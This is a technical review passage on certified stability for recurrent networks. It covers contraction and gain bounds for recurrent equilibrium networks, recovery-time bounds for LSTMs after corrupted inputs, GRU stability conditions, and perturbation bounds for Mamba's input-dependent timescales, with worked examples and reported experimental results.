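Each diagonal block must itself be positive definite. For the upper left block, this requires the linear part to contract on its own, because the neurons may all saturate and stop responding, which leaves v = 0. The lower right block contains the uniqueness condition, with a margin BᵀPB for how strongly the neurons drive the state, so a network that passes the contraction test also has a well-defined implicit layer. The off-diagonal blocks describe the loop from state to neurons and back, and limiting their size limits the strength of that loop.

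Replacing the first P by L²P certifies contraction at a chosen rate L. With A = 0, B = I, D = 0 and C = W, the matrix condition reduces to the test that Gokhale and colleagues use for plain networks.

### From free numbers to certified weights

The blocks still contain products of unknowns. Revay and colleagues remove them with the redundant matrix E, writing F = EA, G = EB, M = ΛC and N = ΛD. They take the metric to be P = EᵀS⁻¹E, where S is another positive definite matrix. Since (E − S)ᵀS⁻¹(E − S) has no negative eigenvalues, P is at least as large as E + Eᵀ − S. It is therefore enough for the following matrix to be positive definite:

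| | | |
|---|---|---|
| E + Eᵀ − S | −Mᵀ | Fᵀ |
| −M | 2Λ − N − Nᵀ | Gᵀ |
| F | G | S |

This is an LMI, which a solver could check. But a positive definite matrix is easy to make directly, so one can start from the matrix and work back to the weights. For n states and q neurons, with D below the diagonal, the steps are:

1. Fill a square matrix X with 2n + q rows with any numbers and compute H = XᵀX + εI, where ε is a small positive constant. H is positive definite because zᵀHz = |Xz|² + ε|z|².
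2. Cut H into blocks of the same sizes as above and read off F = H₃₁, G = H₃₂, S = H₃₃ and M = −H₂₁.
3. Choose any matrix Y and set E = ½(H₁₁ + S + Y − Yᵀ). Then E + Eᵀ − S equals H₁₁, as the first block requires. E is invertible because E + Eᵀ is positive definite.
4. Take half the diagonal of H₂₂ as Λ, and the entries of H₂₂ below the diagonal, with their signs reversed, as N.
5. Compute A = E⁻¹F, B = E⁻¹G, C = Λ⁻¹M and D = Λ⁻¹N.

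The input weights, output weights and constants don't affect contraction and remain free. A full D needs another q² + q free numbers.

For example, if the network has one state and one neuron, and X has rows (2, −1, 1), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1), the steps give A = 0.571, B = 0.286 and C = 0.8, ignoring ε. An error in the state shrinks to between 0.57 and 0.80 of its size at each step, depending on the neuron's slope. If a large gradient step changes the first entry of X from 2 to 20, the range becomes 0.10 to 0.14. No choice of X can bring A up to 1, because A = 2H₃₁/(H₁₁ + H₃₃), and in a positive definite matrix |H₃₁| is less than √(H₁₁H₃₃), which never exceeds the average of H₁₁ and H₃₃.

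The matrix D adds flexibility, and Manchester and colleagues point out that it also makes the direct construction straightforward by removing a restriction on the middle block. In a robust RNN, N is zero, so that block has to be diagonal, which XᵀX generally isn't.

The certificate holds for randomly drawn weights and after every training update. It guarantees only that the contraction rate is below 1, and training may bring that rate very close to 1 unless the designer fixes L in advance.

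### Limiting the effect of changed inputs

Contraction removes the effect of the initial state but sets no particular limit on the effect of a changed input. The earlier recurrence hₜ = 0.9hₜ₋₁ + xₜ has an incremental gain of 10 if its output is hₜ and 1,000 if its output is 100hₜ, but contracts at the same rate in both cases. Conversely, the recurrence hₜ = 2hₜ₋₁ has an incremental gain of zero if its output is always zero, even though errors in its state double at every step.

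An incremental gain of at most γ means that, for two runs from the same initial state and up to any step T,

Σ|Δyₜ|² ≤ γ² Σ|Δxₜ|²,

where Δy and Δx are the differences between their outputs and inputs. If the initial states differ, the right side gains a constant that depends only on those states. The bound concerns totals over the sequence. With γ = 1, a change of 0.1 at each of 100 steps allows the output to differ by as much as 1 at a single step.

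To certify the bound, Revay and colleagues require the squared length V of the state difference to satisfy

Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁ ≤ γ|Δxₜ|² − |Δyₜ|²/γ.

Summing over all steps leaves the final V minus the initial V on the left side. The initial V is zero and the final V cannot be negative, so the right side must also sum to at least zero, which is the gain bound. This condition can also be written as a matrix inequality, and the direct construction satisfies it by adding terms to H that depend on γ and the input and output weights. Every network built this way also contracts. A REN built only for contraction always has a finite gain, but that gain may be large.

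Revay and colleagues measured the cost of the bound on vibration data from an F-16 aircraft with a shaker mounted on its wing. The model had to predict the readings of three accelerometers. They also searched by gradient ascent for pairs of inputs that exposed the largest gain:

| Prescribed gain bound | Largest gain found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
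| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| none | 91.0 | 16.2% |

Contraction by itself does not seem to have reduced accuracy here, since the REN without a gain bound fitted slightly better than an LSTM with a similar number of parameters. A tight gain bound nearly doubled the error. The flexibility of the implicit layer also mattered. A robust RNN, likewise constrained only to contract, had an error of 24%. But vibrations in an airframe die out, so the task suits a contracting model. *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN* (2025) reports mildly larger errors on a simulated chain of masses and springs for a REN whose inverse must also contract.

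### A robot arm that infers its payload

*BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy et al., 2026) uses both guarantees in a controller for a robot arm that picks up objects of unknown weight. The controller plans the arm's movements with a standard model of the arm plus a learned correction to the predicted joint torques. The correction depends on a context of ten numbers, which a REN infers from recent joint positions, velocities and torque errors. The REN has ten states, ten neurons and a gain bound of 0.5. A low-pass filter damps fast changes in the measurements before they reach the REN.

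The filter and the gain bound together limit how much a disturbance can alter the context. At 50 samples a second, the filter passes about 14% of a 5 Hz sine wave and 4% of a 10 Hz one. With the gain bound, the certified long-run limits are half these figures. The root-mean-square change in the context is at most 7% of the root-mean-square disturbance at 5 Hz and 2% at 10 Hz, with each measurement scaled by its standard deviation in the training data.

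Schulze and colleagues compared the REN with an LSTM behind the same filter on a real Franka Panda arm lifting 3 kg and 2 kg dumbbells. In the disturbed runs, they added 5 Hz and 10 Hz waves to the network's torque inputs for five of the seven joints.

| Controller | Position error (rad) | Velocity error (rad/s) | Torque error (Nm) | Acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned correction | 0.033 | 0.048 | 2.97 | 0.82 |
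| LSTM | 0.015 | 0.071 | 1.85 | 2.35 |
| REN | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| LSTM, disturbed | 0.018 | 0.317 | 4.00 | 13.78 |
| REN, disturbed | 0.025 | 0.055 | 1.31 | 1.70 |

The disturbance barely changed the REN's behaviour but made the arm shake violently under the LSTM. Yet the LSTM kept the joints closer to their planned positions in both conditions. It was also more accurate in simulation, where its median position error over 600 runs was 28% of the uncorrected controller's, against 45% for the REN. The two networks differ in architecture, contraction and gain bound, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made the REN's motion smoother.

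The certificate covers only the context. A bound on the torque prediction also needs a Lipschitz constant for the learned correction, and Schulze and colleagues only estimated that constant from samples. They also do not prove that the arm and controller are stable together, a question that arises whenever an estimator's output feeds back into its own inputs.

### Smaller and faster versions

A trained REN may be too large for the device that has to run it. In *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, Shakib (2025) reduces the dimension of the hidden state while preserving both the contraction guarantee and the gain bound. The smaller state represents a point in a chosen subspace of the original state space. Each step applies the original update to that point, then moves the result to the nearest point in the subspace, measuring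 distance in the certificate's metric P. This projection never moves two points further apart, so the smaller network contracts at least as fast as the original is certified to.

This works for any subspace, even a one-dimensional one, but the accuracy depends on the choice. Shakib's algorithm searches for a subspace that preserves the response of the linear part. In a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and a gain bound of 2, it reduced the number of states to ten, with output errors less than a tenth the size of the outputs. The method doesn't reduce the number of neurons, and the test doesn't show how well it works on a REN trained for a real task.

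The implicit layer also adds computation. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) sets D to zero and replaces the neurons with a deep feed-forward network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. If the linear part has a gain below 1 from that network's output back to its input, differences shrink each time they go round the loop, and the whole model contracts. On a graphics processor, inference ran 14.5 to 45.7 times faster than with a REN of similar size. Accuracy was slightly lower on the F-16 data and on images read pixel by pixel, but higher on a state estimation task. The feed-forward part can also use convolutions, which are hard to build into a REN's implicit layer without losing the certificate.

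### What a REN cannot represent

Any two runs of a REN with the same inputs converge, so no REN can reproduce the one-bit cell, a counter that keeps an exact total, or an oscillator whose phase depends on its initial state. As in every contracting network, its memory of old inputs fades. Because P is constant, the class also excludes systems that contract only in a metric that varies over the state space.

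A REN can still follow a system that doesn't contract if it receives measurements of that system. Revay and colleagues simulated a reaction–diffusion equation of a kind used to model combustion. Two simulations from different starting states did not converge to each other, so no REN could imitate the equation from its boundary input alone. They then trained a REN with 51 states and 200 neurons to estimate the whole profile from the boundary value and one measurement in the middle. Its estimate started from the wrong state but quickly converged to the true one, because the measurement supplied information about the starting state that the REN could not retain.

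## Recovery time of an LSTM after a corrupted input

LSTMs are a standard choice for modelling machines and industrial plants. Unlike a REN, an LSTM is not guaranteed by design to be contracting, so engineers have to check for contraction after training or encourage it during training.

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step: a cell state c and a vector h computed from it. LSTM papers usually call only h the hidden state, but here the term covers both. The update is

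cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ,

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ),

with every product taken unit by unit. The gates fₜ, iₜ and oₜ contain numbers between 0 and 1. The forget gate fₜ sets how much old content stays in the cell, the input gate iₜ sets how much of a new candidate gₜ enters, and the output gate oₜ sets how much of the cell appears in h. Each gate applies the logistic sigmoid to a weighted sum of the input xₜ, the previous hₜ₋₁ and a bias. The candidate applies tanh to another such sum.

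If the gates and the candidate depended only on the input, an error in the cell state c would be multiplied by the forget gate's value fₜ at each step. But an error in c also changes the hidden state h, which feeds into the gates and the candidate at the next step. The error can therefore keep fₜ close to 1 and so last longer.

### From corrupted input to recovered output

Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, measure how long such an error lasts. Suppose a nominal run and a perturbed run receive the same inputs from step t₀ onwards. The recovery time is the number of steps after t₀ until their outputs differ by at most a tolerance e and stay that close. If this never happens, the recovery time is infinite.

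An LSTM that satisfies δISS has a finite recovery time for every positive tolerance. *Model predictive control design for dynamical systems learned by Long Short-Term Memory* (2019) gave conditions on the weights of a single-layer LSTM that guarantee δISS. Yoshihara and colleagues point out that such results did not estimate how long recovery takes. The new bound on recovery time uses only the weights and covers every input sequence within a stated range.

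### Bounding the gates

The argument starts with the largest value each gate can take. Since h always lies between −1 and 1 and the inputs have a known range, the sum entering each gate has an upper limit, which the weights determine. Let F, I and O be the resulting upper bounds on the three gates, and G the bound on the size of the candidate. If no entry of c exceeds

C = IG/(1 − F)

in size, then none exceeds it at the next step either, because FC + IG = C. The cell state therefore can't leave this range, and h can't exceed O tanh(C). Control theorists call such a region an invariant set.

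Earlier work stopped there, but Yoshihara and colleagues observe that O tanh(C) is below 1, so the initial bound on h was looser than necessary. Putting the smaller bound back into the gates gives smaller values of F, I, O and G, and therefore a smaller C. Each repetition yields a smaller invariant set. An LSTM's state usually starts at zero, which is inside all of these sets.

Now compare two runs with the same inputs. The difference in what they retain from the old cell state splits into two parts:

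f₁c₁ − f₂c₂ = f₁(c₁ − c₂) + (f₁ − f₂)c₂.

The first part is at most F times the old difference in c. For the other part, the slope of the sigmoid is at most ¼, so the two forget gates differ by at most ¼‖U_f‖ times the difference in h, where U_f holds the forget gate's weights on h. Treating the new content in the same way, and writing Δc and Δh for the lengths of the differences, gives

new Δc ≤ F·Δc + α·Δh, with α = ¼‖U_f‖C + I‖U_g‖ + ¼‖U_i‖G,

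new Δh ≤ O·(new Δc) + q·Δh, with q = ¼‖U_o‖tanh(C).

However many units the layer has, two numbers now describe the distance between the runs. At each step, a matrix with rows (F, α) and (OF, Oα + q) bounds their new values. If its spectral radius ρ is below 1, both differences die out and the LSTM satisfies δISS. Multiplying out the condition gives

Oα < (1 − F)(1 − q).

The left side measures how strongly an error in h returns to h through the cell. On the right, 1 − F is the minimum share of a cell error that the forget gate removes.

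Take an LSTM with one unit, inputs between −1 and 1, input weights of 0.1, recurrent weights of 0.5 and no biases. At first, h can be as large as 1, so the sum entering each gate is at most 0.6 and F is 0.646. Repeating the calculation gives the following values, where the last column assumes an output equal to h and a tolerance of 0.01:

| Tightening rounds | Largest cell state | Largest h | Spectral radius | Bound on recovery (steps) |
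|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 1.010 | none |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.830 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.755 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.705 | 11 |

This network narrowly fails the original test but passes comfortably after one round. With zero input, small errors near its resting state are multiplied by 0.625 per step in the long run, so the final bound is fairly tight.

### From a spectral radius to a number of steps

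The invariant set also limits how far apart the two runs can be when the inputs return to normal. In a layer with n units, that distance is at most 2√n·S, where S is the length of the vector (C, O tanh(C)). After t more steps, the outputs differ by at most

‖U_y‖ · μ(t) · ρᵗ · 2√n·S,

where U_y holds the output weights and μ(t) allows for transient growth in the 2-by-2 matrix. The recovery bound is the first step from which this expression stays below e.

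Recovery time depends most on the spectral radius ρ. If we ignore μ(t), an error takes about 44 steps to shrink a hundredfold at ρ = 0.9 and about 228 at ρ = 0.98. Doubling the initial distance adds only about 7 steps at ρ = 0.9 and 34 at ρ = 0.98. Tightening reduces ρ and also brings the worst pair of states closer together.

In a stack of LSTM layers, every layer must pass the test. Each layer above the first keeps receiving the decaying error from the layer below, so the bound gains a factor that grows with time (t + 1 for two layers), but the exponential decay eventually outweighs this growth.

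The corrupted inputs must stay within the range used to compute the bounds, which a designer can ensure by clipping sensor readings. A hardware fault that writes a huge number directly into the cell state c could put the state outside the invariant set, where this recovery bound doesn't apply.

### Random networks and a pair of water tanks

Yoshihara and colleagues first tested the bound on 20 randomly initialised one-unit LSTMs. Twenty rounds of tightening reduced the spectral radius by 32% on average and made the guarantee apply to all 20 models. The bounds on recovery time also moved closer to the measured values.

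The test was mild. The input was constant at 0.5 except for a single step at 1.0, and with input weights of at most 0.1, this changed the sum entering a gate by at most 0.05. But the bound has to cover the two most distant states in the invariant set. Yoshihara and colleagues also replaced infinite bounds with 100 when averaging the estimation errors, so part of the measured improvement depends on that choice.

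Their more realistic test used a simulated pair of water tanks, in which a pump fills one tank and that tank drains into the other. An LSTM with 22 units predicted the next water levels from the pump setting and noisy readings of the current levels. To encourage fast recovery, Yoshihara and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss:

λ · max(ρ − 1 + ε, 0).

The penalty disappears once ρ is at most 1 − ε, so a larger ε requires faster recovery. As ε was raised from 0.1 to 0.5 in experiments, recovery times tended to fall while prediction errors rose. An ε of 0.5 is close to the limit of the method, because the bound F is never below 0.5 and ρ is never below F, so no LSTM can get a certified factor below 0.5 per step.

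Tightening helped much less here than in the random networks, possibly because C was large and the bound on the output gate, O, was near 1. Tightening works by lowering the limit on h, which is O tanh(C). With a large C and an O near 1, this limit stays near 1 and the next round changes almost nothing.

Yoshihara and colleagues also compared the penalty, with ε = 0.05, with the more direct method of adding random pulses to the sensor readings during training. In the test, both level sensors read too high for 11 steps, by 1 or by 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows recovery times as a percentage of those of the standard model:

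| Training | Mean prediction error | Recovery time, readings 1 too high | Recovery time, readings 9 too high | Largest deviation, 1 too high | Largest deviation, 9 too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.007 | 100% | 100% | 0.03 | 1.23 |
| Pulses up to 1 | 0.017 | 80% | 71% | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Pulses up to 10 | 0.012 | 21% | 20% | 0.26 | 5.88 |
| Penalty | 0.010 | 4% | 4% | 0.21 | 2.80 |

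The penalised model recovered about 25 times faster than the standard one, but the faulty readings initially threw its predictions off by more than twice as much. This is probably because a model with a shorter memory relies more on its current readings. It would also average out less of the ordinary sensor noise, which may account for some of the extra prediction error. Like contraction in general, the penalty does not directly limit how large an error a bad input can cause. Yoshihara and colleagues suggest deriving an explicit bound, which would serve the same purpose as a REN's gain bound.

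Only the penalised model had a finite recovery bound, which was nearly 19 times its longest measured recovery. The standard model had a spectral radius of 1.5 × 10¹¹, but it did recover in the test. Weights of ordinary size can produce a number this large. Each gate in this network sums 25 terms, from 22 units and 3 inputs. If the weights average 1 in size, the bound on the sum is 25, the forget gate's bound F comes within about 10⁻¹¹ of 1, and C, which has 1 − F in its denominator, becomes very large. The forget gate would open that far only if every input and every unit took its most unfavourable value at once.

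### Other conditions for gated networks

Bonassi, La Bella and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Long-Short Term Memory networks*, extended the single-layer δISS condition to stacked LSTMs. Their test is essentially the one above without tightening, but their gate bounds use the absolute value of each bias. If the other terms add up to at most 0.6, a forget bias of −2 gives F = 0.93 under their rule, while Yoshihara and colleagues keep the sign of the bias and get 0.5. Bonassi and colleagues used their condition to train a certified model of a real brake-by-wire system, in which a motor builds up the brake pressure. The network, with two layers of eight units, achieved a fit of 88.6%, where 100% is perfect. A linear model of the same data had larger steady errors and sometimes predicted negative pressures.

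The GRU has no separate cell state. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate between −1 and 1, so a state that starts in that range stays there. An update gate sets the weight on the old state, and a reset gate scales the old state before it enters the candidate. Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, prove that a GRU starting in that range satisfies δISS if

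‖U_g‖(R + ¼‖U_r‖) + ¼‖U_z‖(1 + G)/(1 − Z) < 1.

Here Z and R bound the update and reset gates, G bounds the candidate, and each U holds the corresponding weights on the state. The norm is the largest row sum of absolute values. They also give a version for larger starting states but say it may be very conservative. *Lur'e-Postnikov Stability Analysis of Closed-Loop Control Systems* (2025), which studies GRUs used as sensors in feedback loops, attributes the conservatism of these conditions to worst-case norm bounds and Lipschitz constants that must hold everywhere.

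A simpler LSTM condition guarantees less. De Carli, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2025), in *Infinity-Norm-Based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory Networks*, require

F + I‖U_g‖ < 1,

with the same row-sum norm. The earlier condition of this kind multiplied the second term by O and used the spectral norm. Dropping O leaves fewer weights in the penalty, which De Carli and colleagues expect to make training more stable. But both conditions establish only input-to-state stability, which limits how far a single run can be from zero, given its starting point and inputs. Two runs with the same non-zero inputs could still remain apart. The one-unit example above passes the new test, with a value of 0.968, even though it fails the untightened test for δISS.

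Penalties discourage violations of the condition but don't rule them out, so De Carli and colleagues also save a set of weights during training only if it satisfies the condition and improves the validation error. On data from an industrial oven that shrinks plastic film around packs of bottles, their LSTM predicted temperatures better than LSTMs and GRUs trained without the penalty. The oven is itself stable, so the constraint was consistent with the system that produced the data.

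Another option is to redesign the gates. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos-Free Networks are Stable Recurrent Neural Networks*, start from a network with the update

hₜ = fₜ tanh(hₜ₋₁) + iₜ tanh(Wxₜ + b).

The LSTM's gates depend on its state, and the trained versions consistently failed a sufficient condition for incremental input-to-state stability (δISS). De Carli and colleagues then made the gates depend only on the layer's input. Two runs of a layer with the same inputs therefore have identical gates, and the difference between them shrinks at least by the factor F at every step, whatever the weights. Stacking such layers preserves δISS.

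The change reduced accuracy slightly. For a simulated chemical reactor, the fit fell from 96.1% to 95.6%, compared with 96.5% for an LSTM trained with a stability penalty. For a system of four water tanks, it fell from 94.0% to 92.6%, and about half of that drop came from the first 25 steps, before the networks had settled. As with a REN, training can still bring the contraction factor close to 1, so guaranteeing a required recovery time takes a separate constraint.

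### Long memory and unstable systems

Yoshihara and colleagues expect their bound to become less accurate, and their penalty to do more harm, as tasks depend more on long-term memory. The inequality Oα < (1 − F)(1 − q) can be severely restrictive for such tasks. If a task needs a forget gate that can reach 0.99, the right side is at most 0.01. On the left, O and I are never below 0.5, so ‖U_g‖ must be below 0.04, and the state can barely influence the new content. The limit on ‖U_f‖ is usually even stricter, because C then contains a factor of 100. Similarly, if a GRU's update gate can reach 0.99, its condition requires ‖U_z‖ to be below 0.04.

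This is less restrictive than Miller and Hardt's LSTM constraint, which kept the forget gate below 0.64. An LSTM can have both a long memory and a certificate, provided that its gates and candidate depend almost entirely on the current input. The two-tank experiment doesn't show how well such a model would perform on a task that needs long memory, because the sensors supplied the current water levels at every step.

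Yoshihara and colleagues also warn that their method can be counterproductive for unstable systems. If two copies of a system move apart under the same inputs, an LSTM that satisfies δISS and receives only those inputs can't follow both, and neither can a REN. A stronger penalty only makes the LSTM's runs converge sooner.

*Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) limits its method to plants that satisfy δISS themselves. For other plants, it recommends adding an inner feedback loop that makes the plant satisfy δISS, then training the LSTM on the plant and loop together.

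## Mamba and the effect of input-dependent timescales

The gates of an LSTM depend on its state, which is why its certificates restrict the recurrent weights so severely. Mamba, a selective state-space model that Albert Gu and Tri Dao introduced in 2023, avoids this dependence. Like the redesigned networks of De Carli and colleagues, each Mamba layer computes its gates only from that layer's recent inputs. Two runs of a layer with the same inputs therefore apply the same update at every step, so it is easy to calculate how much of an error in the state remains. The effect of changing the inputs is harder to analyze, because the change also affects how quickly the layer forgets.

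### One cell as a weighted average

The recurrent part of a Mamba layer consists of many separate one-number recurrences, which Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, call cells. Each cell has a decay rate λ > 0 that stays fixed after training. At every step, the layer computes a target cₜ and a positive timescale Δₜ from its input. The cell then moves towards the target as if the equation dh/ds = −λ(h − cₜ) had run for a time Δₜ, which gives

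hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)cₜ, with aₜ = exp(−λΔₜ).

The new state is a weighted average of the old state and the target. With λ = 1, a timescale of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and a timescale of 3 keeps 5%. The layer can thus ignore an input by using a timescale near zero, or overwrite its state by using a large one.

Suppose a fault changes the state but not the inputs. The targets cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, so the error follows eₜ = aₜeₜ₋₁. After t steps, the remaining fraction is

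exp(−λ(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₜ)).

Since every aₜ lies between 0 and 1, the error never grows, even temporarily. In terms of the accumulated timescales, it decays at the constant rate λ.

An error may still take arbitrarily many steps to decay. Mamba computes its timescale as softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(z)), where z is a weighted sum computed from the input. Softplus is always positive but has no positive lower bound. At z = −10, the timescale is about 0.000045, and a cell with λ = 1 would need about 15,300 such steps to halve an error. If the timescales shrink quickly enough, part of the error never decays. With Δₜ = 1/t² and λ = 1, for example, the timescales add up to only 1.64, so 19% of the error remains. No single factor L < 1 therefore works for every input sequence, so the cell is not contracting. A positive lower bound on the timescale, which Humphries and Midgley call a floor, would make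 it contract.

The state stays bounded without a floor. If no target exceeds M in size and the state starts between −M and M, it stays in that range because each update is a weighted average of the state and a target. The proof depends on the two weights adding up to 1. An LSTM's input and forget gates are separate, which is why the bound on its cell state could become so large. A generic verification method that bounded Mamba's two weights separately would have the same problem. Humphries and Midgley tried this on a trained model and got ranges for the state that were about 95 times too wide.

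### Two runs with different updates

If an input changes, the two runs no longer share their weights. For example, in a cell with λ = 1, a state of 1 and a target of −1, a small change in the input might raise the timescale from 0.1 to 0.11 without affecting the target. The new state is then 0.810 in the nominal run and 0.792 in the perturbed one, a difference of 0.018 even though both runs had the same previous state and the same target.

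Let primes mark the quantities of the perturbed run, and let eₜ = hₜ − h′ₜ. Subtracting one update from the other and rearranging gives

eₜ = aₜeₜ₋₁ + (1 − aₜ)(cₜ − c′ₜ) + (aₜ − a′ₜ)(h′ₜ₋₁ − c′ₜ).

The old error shrinks by the factor aₜ, and the change in the target has the same weight as the target itself. The last term comes from the changed timescale, and its size depends on how far the perturbed state is from its target. That distance can be as large as 2M, even if the two runs were identical until then.

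S4, an earlier state-space model, has a fixed timescale, so this term is always zero. Yu, Lyu and Erichson (2026) compared S4 with S6, the recurrent core of Mamba, by sampling the same underlying signal more and more finely and checking whether the predictions approached a continuous curve. S4 was stable under this test, while S6 could be more sensitive to the size of the input and to its own selective dynamics, even though its equations also come from a continuous system.

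### What earlier results hold fixed

The first widely used stability result for Mamba leaves out the timescale term. In *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024) asked whether small errors from low-precision arithmetic build up in the recurrence. They computed the largest Lyapunov exponent, which for a single cell is −λ times the long-run average of Δₜ. Because this can't be positive, they concluded that small changes to the state and the input never produce exponentially growing deviations.

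Their proof differentiates each state only with respect to the previous state, so it holds fixed the timescale and the coefficients that write the input into the state and read it out, usually called B and C. This is enough to analyze a fault in the state but not a changed input, because Mamba computes all three quantities from the input. Errors can also persist forever when the exponent is zero, as in the example with Δₜ = 1/t².

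Halloran and colleagues also measured the effect of low precision in experiments where rounding errors did affect the timescale. They ran pretrained Mamba language models in two 16-bit number formats and compared their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test with those at full precision. The scores changed by an average of 0.10 percentage points in one format and 0.48 in the other. For Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same text, the changes were 0.13 and 0.41. Rounding errors evidently did not grow large in these Mamba models, although the theorem doesn't fully explain why.

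Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, work in continuous time and treat the input as two signals. A selection signal sets the coefficients, while a driving input pushes the state. They prove input-to-state stability with respect to the driving input, with one bound that holds for every permitted selection signal, on these assumptions:

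- A quadratic Lyapunov function exists whose matrix may vary over time but stays between two positive limits.
- Without a driving input, this function falls at least at a fixed exponential rate, whatever the selection signal.
- The coefficient that multiplies the driving input is bounded.

Assuming a fixed rate amounts to assuming that the decay rate has a positive lower bound. If each input lasts one unit of time, the state of a Mamba cell decays at the rate λΔₜ, which has a positive lower bound only if Δₜ does.

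The theorem treats the selection signal and the driving input as separate, which also limits what it implies about errors. With a fixed selection signal the model is linear, so the bound applies to the difference between two runs with different driving inputs. But Mamba uses the same input for both, so a corrupted input also changes the selection signal. The theorem then bounds the size of each run but not the difference between them.

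Zubić and Scaramuzza also added a training penalty for violating passivity, a related condition that is weaker than the decay assumption above. Passivity means that the recurrent core cannot release more energy than its inputs supply. They applied the penalty to the Mamba part of a forecasting model on seven datasets, including electricity use, traffic and weather, with four forecast lengths each. Violations fell in all 28 cases, by about 92% on average, while the error on clean data changed by less than 0.02%. On inputs corrupted with noise, spikes, gaps and other faults, the penalty made the states slightly smaller but did not improve the forecasts, whose error was 127% higher than on clean inputs with or without it.

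One explanation Zubić and Scaramuzza offer is that the penalty acts only on Mamba's recurrent core, while the rest of the network largely determines how corrupted inputs affect the forecast. Training also included no corrupted inputs. The penalty reduced the violations but did not eliminate them, so the trained models have no certificate.

### An error bound that grows with sequence length

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, let the timescale vary between the two runs. Switching between stable matrices can produce unbounded runs, as with the earlier pair whose product had spectral radius 4. Mamba avoids this because its updates are all samples of one fixed continuous-time system, taken at varying intervals. Cao and colleagues use this property to prove that bounded inputs produce bounded states, but their bound on the effect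 of a changed input grows in proportion to sequence length.

Humphries and Midgley reproduce the argument for a single cell. Suppose the two timescales differ by at most d at every step. Then aₜ and a′ₜ differ by at most λd. The state is at most 2M from its target, so each step adds at most 2Mλd to the gap. Without a floor, these additions are not guaranteed to fade, so the bound after T steps is 2MλdT. With M = 1, λ = 1 and d = 0.001, the bound reaches 2 after 1,000 steps. Two states between −1 and 1 are never more than 2 apart, so the bound is uninformative from then on.

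A floor makes the additions fade, and the bound levels off at a value roughly inversely proportional to the floor. In the same example, this value is about 0.2 with a floor of 0.01 and about 2 with a floor of 0.001.

*Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a Mamba network to predict a system's behaviour for a controller. As a basis for further work, it cites a proof that the recurrence stays bounded when its inputs are bounded. A bounded response alone doesn't make a controller safe, and the paper leaves a full stability analysis of the control loop open.

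### Comparing timescales by their ratio

Humphries and Midgley remove the dependence on length by measuring the change in the timescale as a ratio. They assume that the two timescales differ by at most a factor of exp(ρ) at every step.

A fixed difference of 0.01 is negligible when λΔ is 1, but when λΔ is 0.0001 it changes aₜ by nearly 100 times the weight that the cell gives to its target. A fixed ratio has a small effect in both cases. To see why, write x for λΔₜ, so that the weight on the target is 1 − exp(−x). This function is zero at x = 0 and its graph bends downwards, so multiplying x by a factor k ≥ 1 multiplies the function by at most k. Dividing x by k likewise divides it by at most k. In both cases the weight changes by at most k − 1 times its original value. Setting k = exp(ρ) gives

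|aₜ − a′ₜ| ≤ (exp(ρ) − 1)(1 − aₜ).

Now let η be the largest difference between the two runs' targets, and suppose that the perturbed run's state and targets stay between −M and M. Putting these limits into the formula for eₜ gives

|eₜ| ≤ aₜ|eₜ₋₁| + (1 − aₜ)E, with **E = η + 2M(exp(ρ) − 1)**.

The right side is again a weighted average, this time of the old gap and E. If the gap starts at or below E, it stays there. E therefore bounds the gap between two runs that start from the same state, at every sequence length, and E shrinks to zero as the size of the change does.

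In the earlier error recursion, new errors of size ε could build up to ε/(1 − L). Here the new error at each step is at most (1 − aₜ)E, so when the cell's state decays slowly, new errors also enter slowly. The ratio of this bound to the decay rate 1 − aₜ stays at E however small the timescale becomes.

For M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, which allows the timescales to differ by about 10%, the bound is 0.21. Humphries and Midgley also prove that no bound based only on M, η and ρ can be lower than η + 2M tanh(ρ/2), which is 0.10 in this case. They construct two runs whose states differ by close to this amount. Both runs have very small timescales and the same targets, which alternate between 1 and −1. In one run the timescales are 10% larger whenever the target is 1, and the state settles near +0.05, while in the other they are 10% larger whenever the target is −1, and the state settles near −0.05.

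The bound becomes looser for large changes. At ρ = 0.6 it is 1.64, while the proved lower limit is 0.58. Once the timescales can differ by a factor of 2, E reaches 2M + η and is no better than the limit that follows from the range of the states. The largest possible gap is probably close to the lower limit. Humphries and Midgley searched for it by gradient ascent in sequences of up to 1,000 steps, and the largest gap they found was within 0.01% of the lower limit but not above it.

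The result limits how far the two runs separate while their inputs differ, but it doesn't guarantee recovery afterwards. Once the two runs receive the same inputs again, η and ρ are zero, and the remaining gap is multiplied by aₜ at each step. Without a floor, the recovery time has no finite bound like the one Yoshihara and colleagues derived for LSTMs.

The value of ρ has to come from the network. For softplus, the logarithm of the timescale never changes by more than z does, so a limit on the change in z also limits ρ. The improvement over the bound of Cao and colleagues comes from limiting ρ directly through z. If we know only that the timescales differ by at most 0.001 and never fall below 0.01, their ratio is at most 1.1, and the new bound with M = 1 and η = 0 is 0.2, about the same as the old one.

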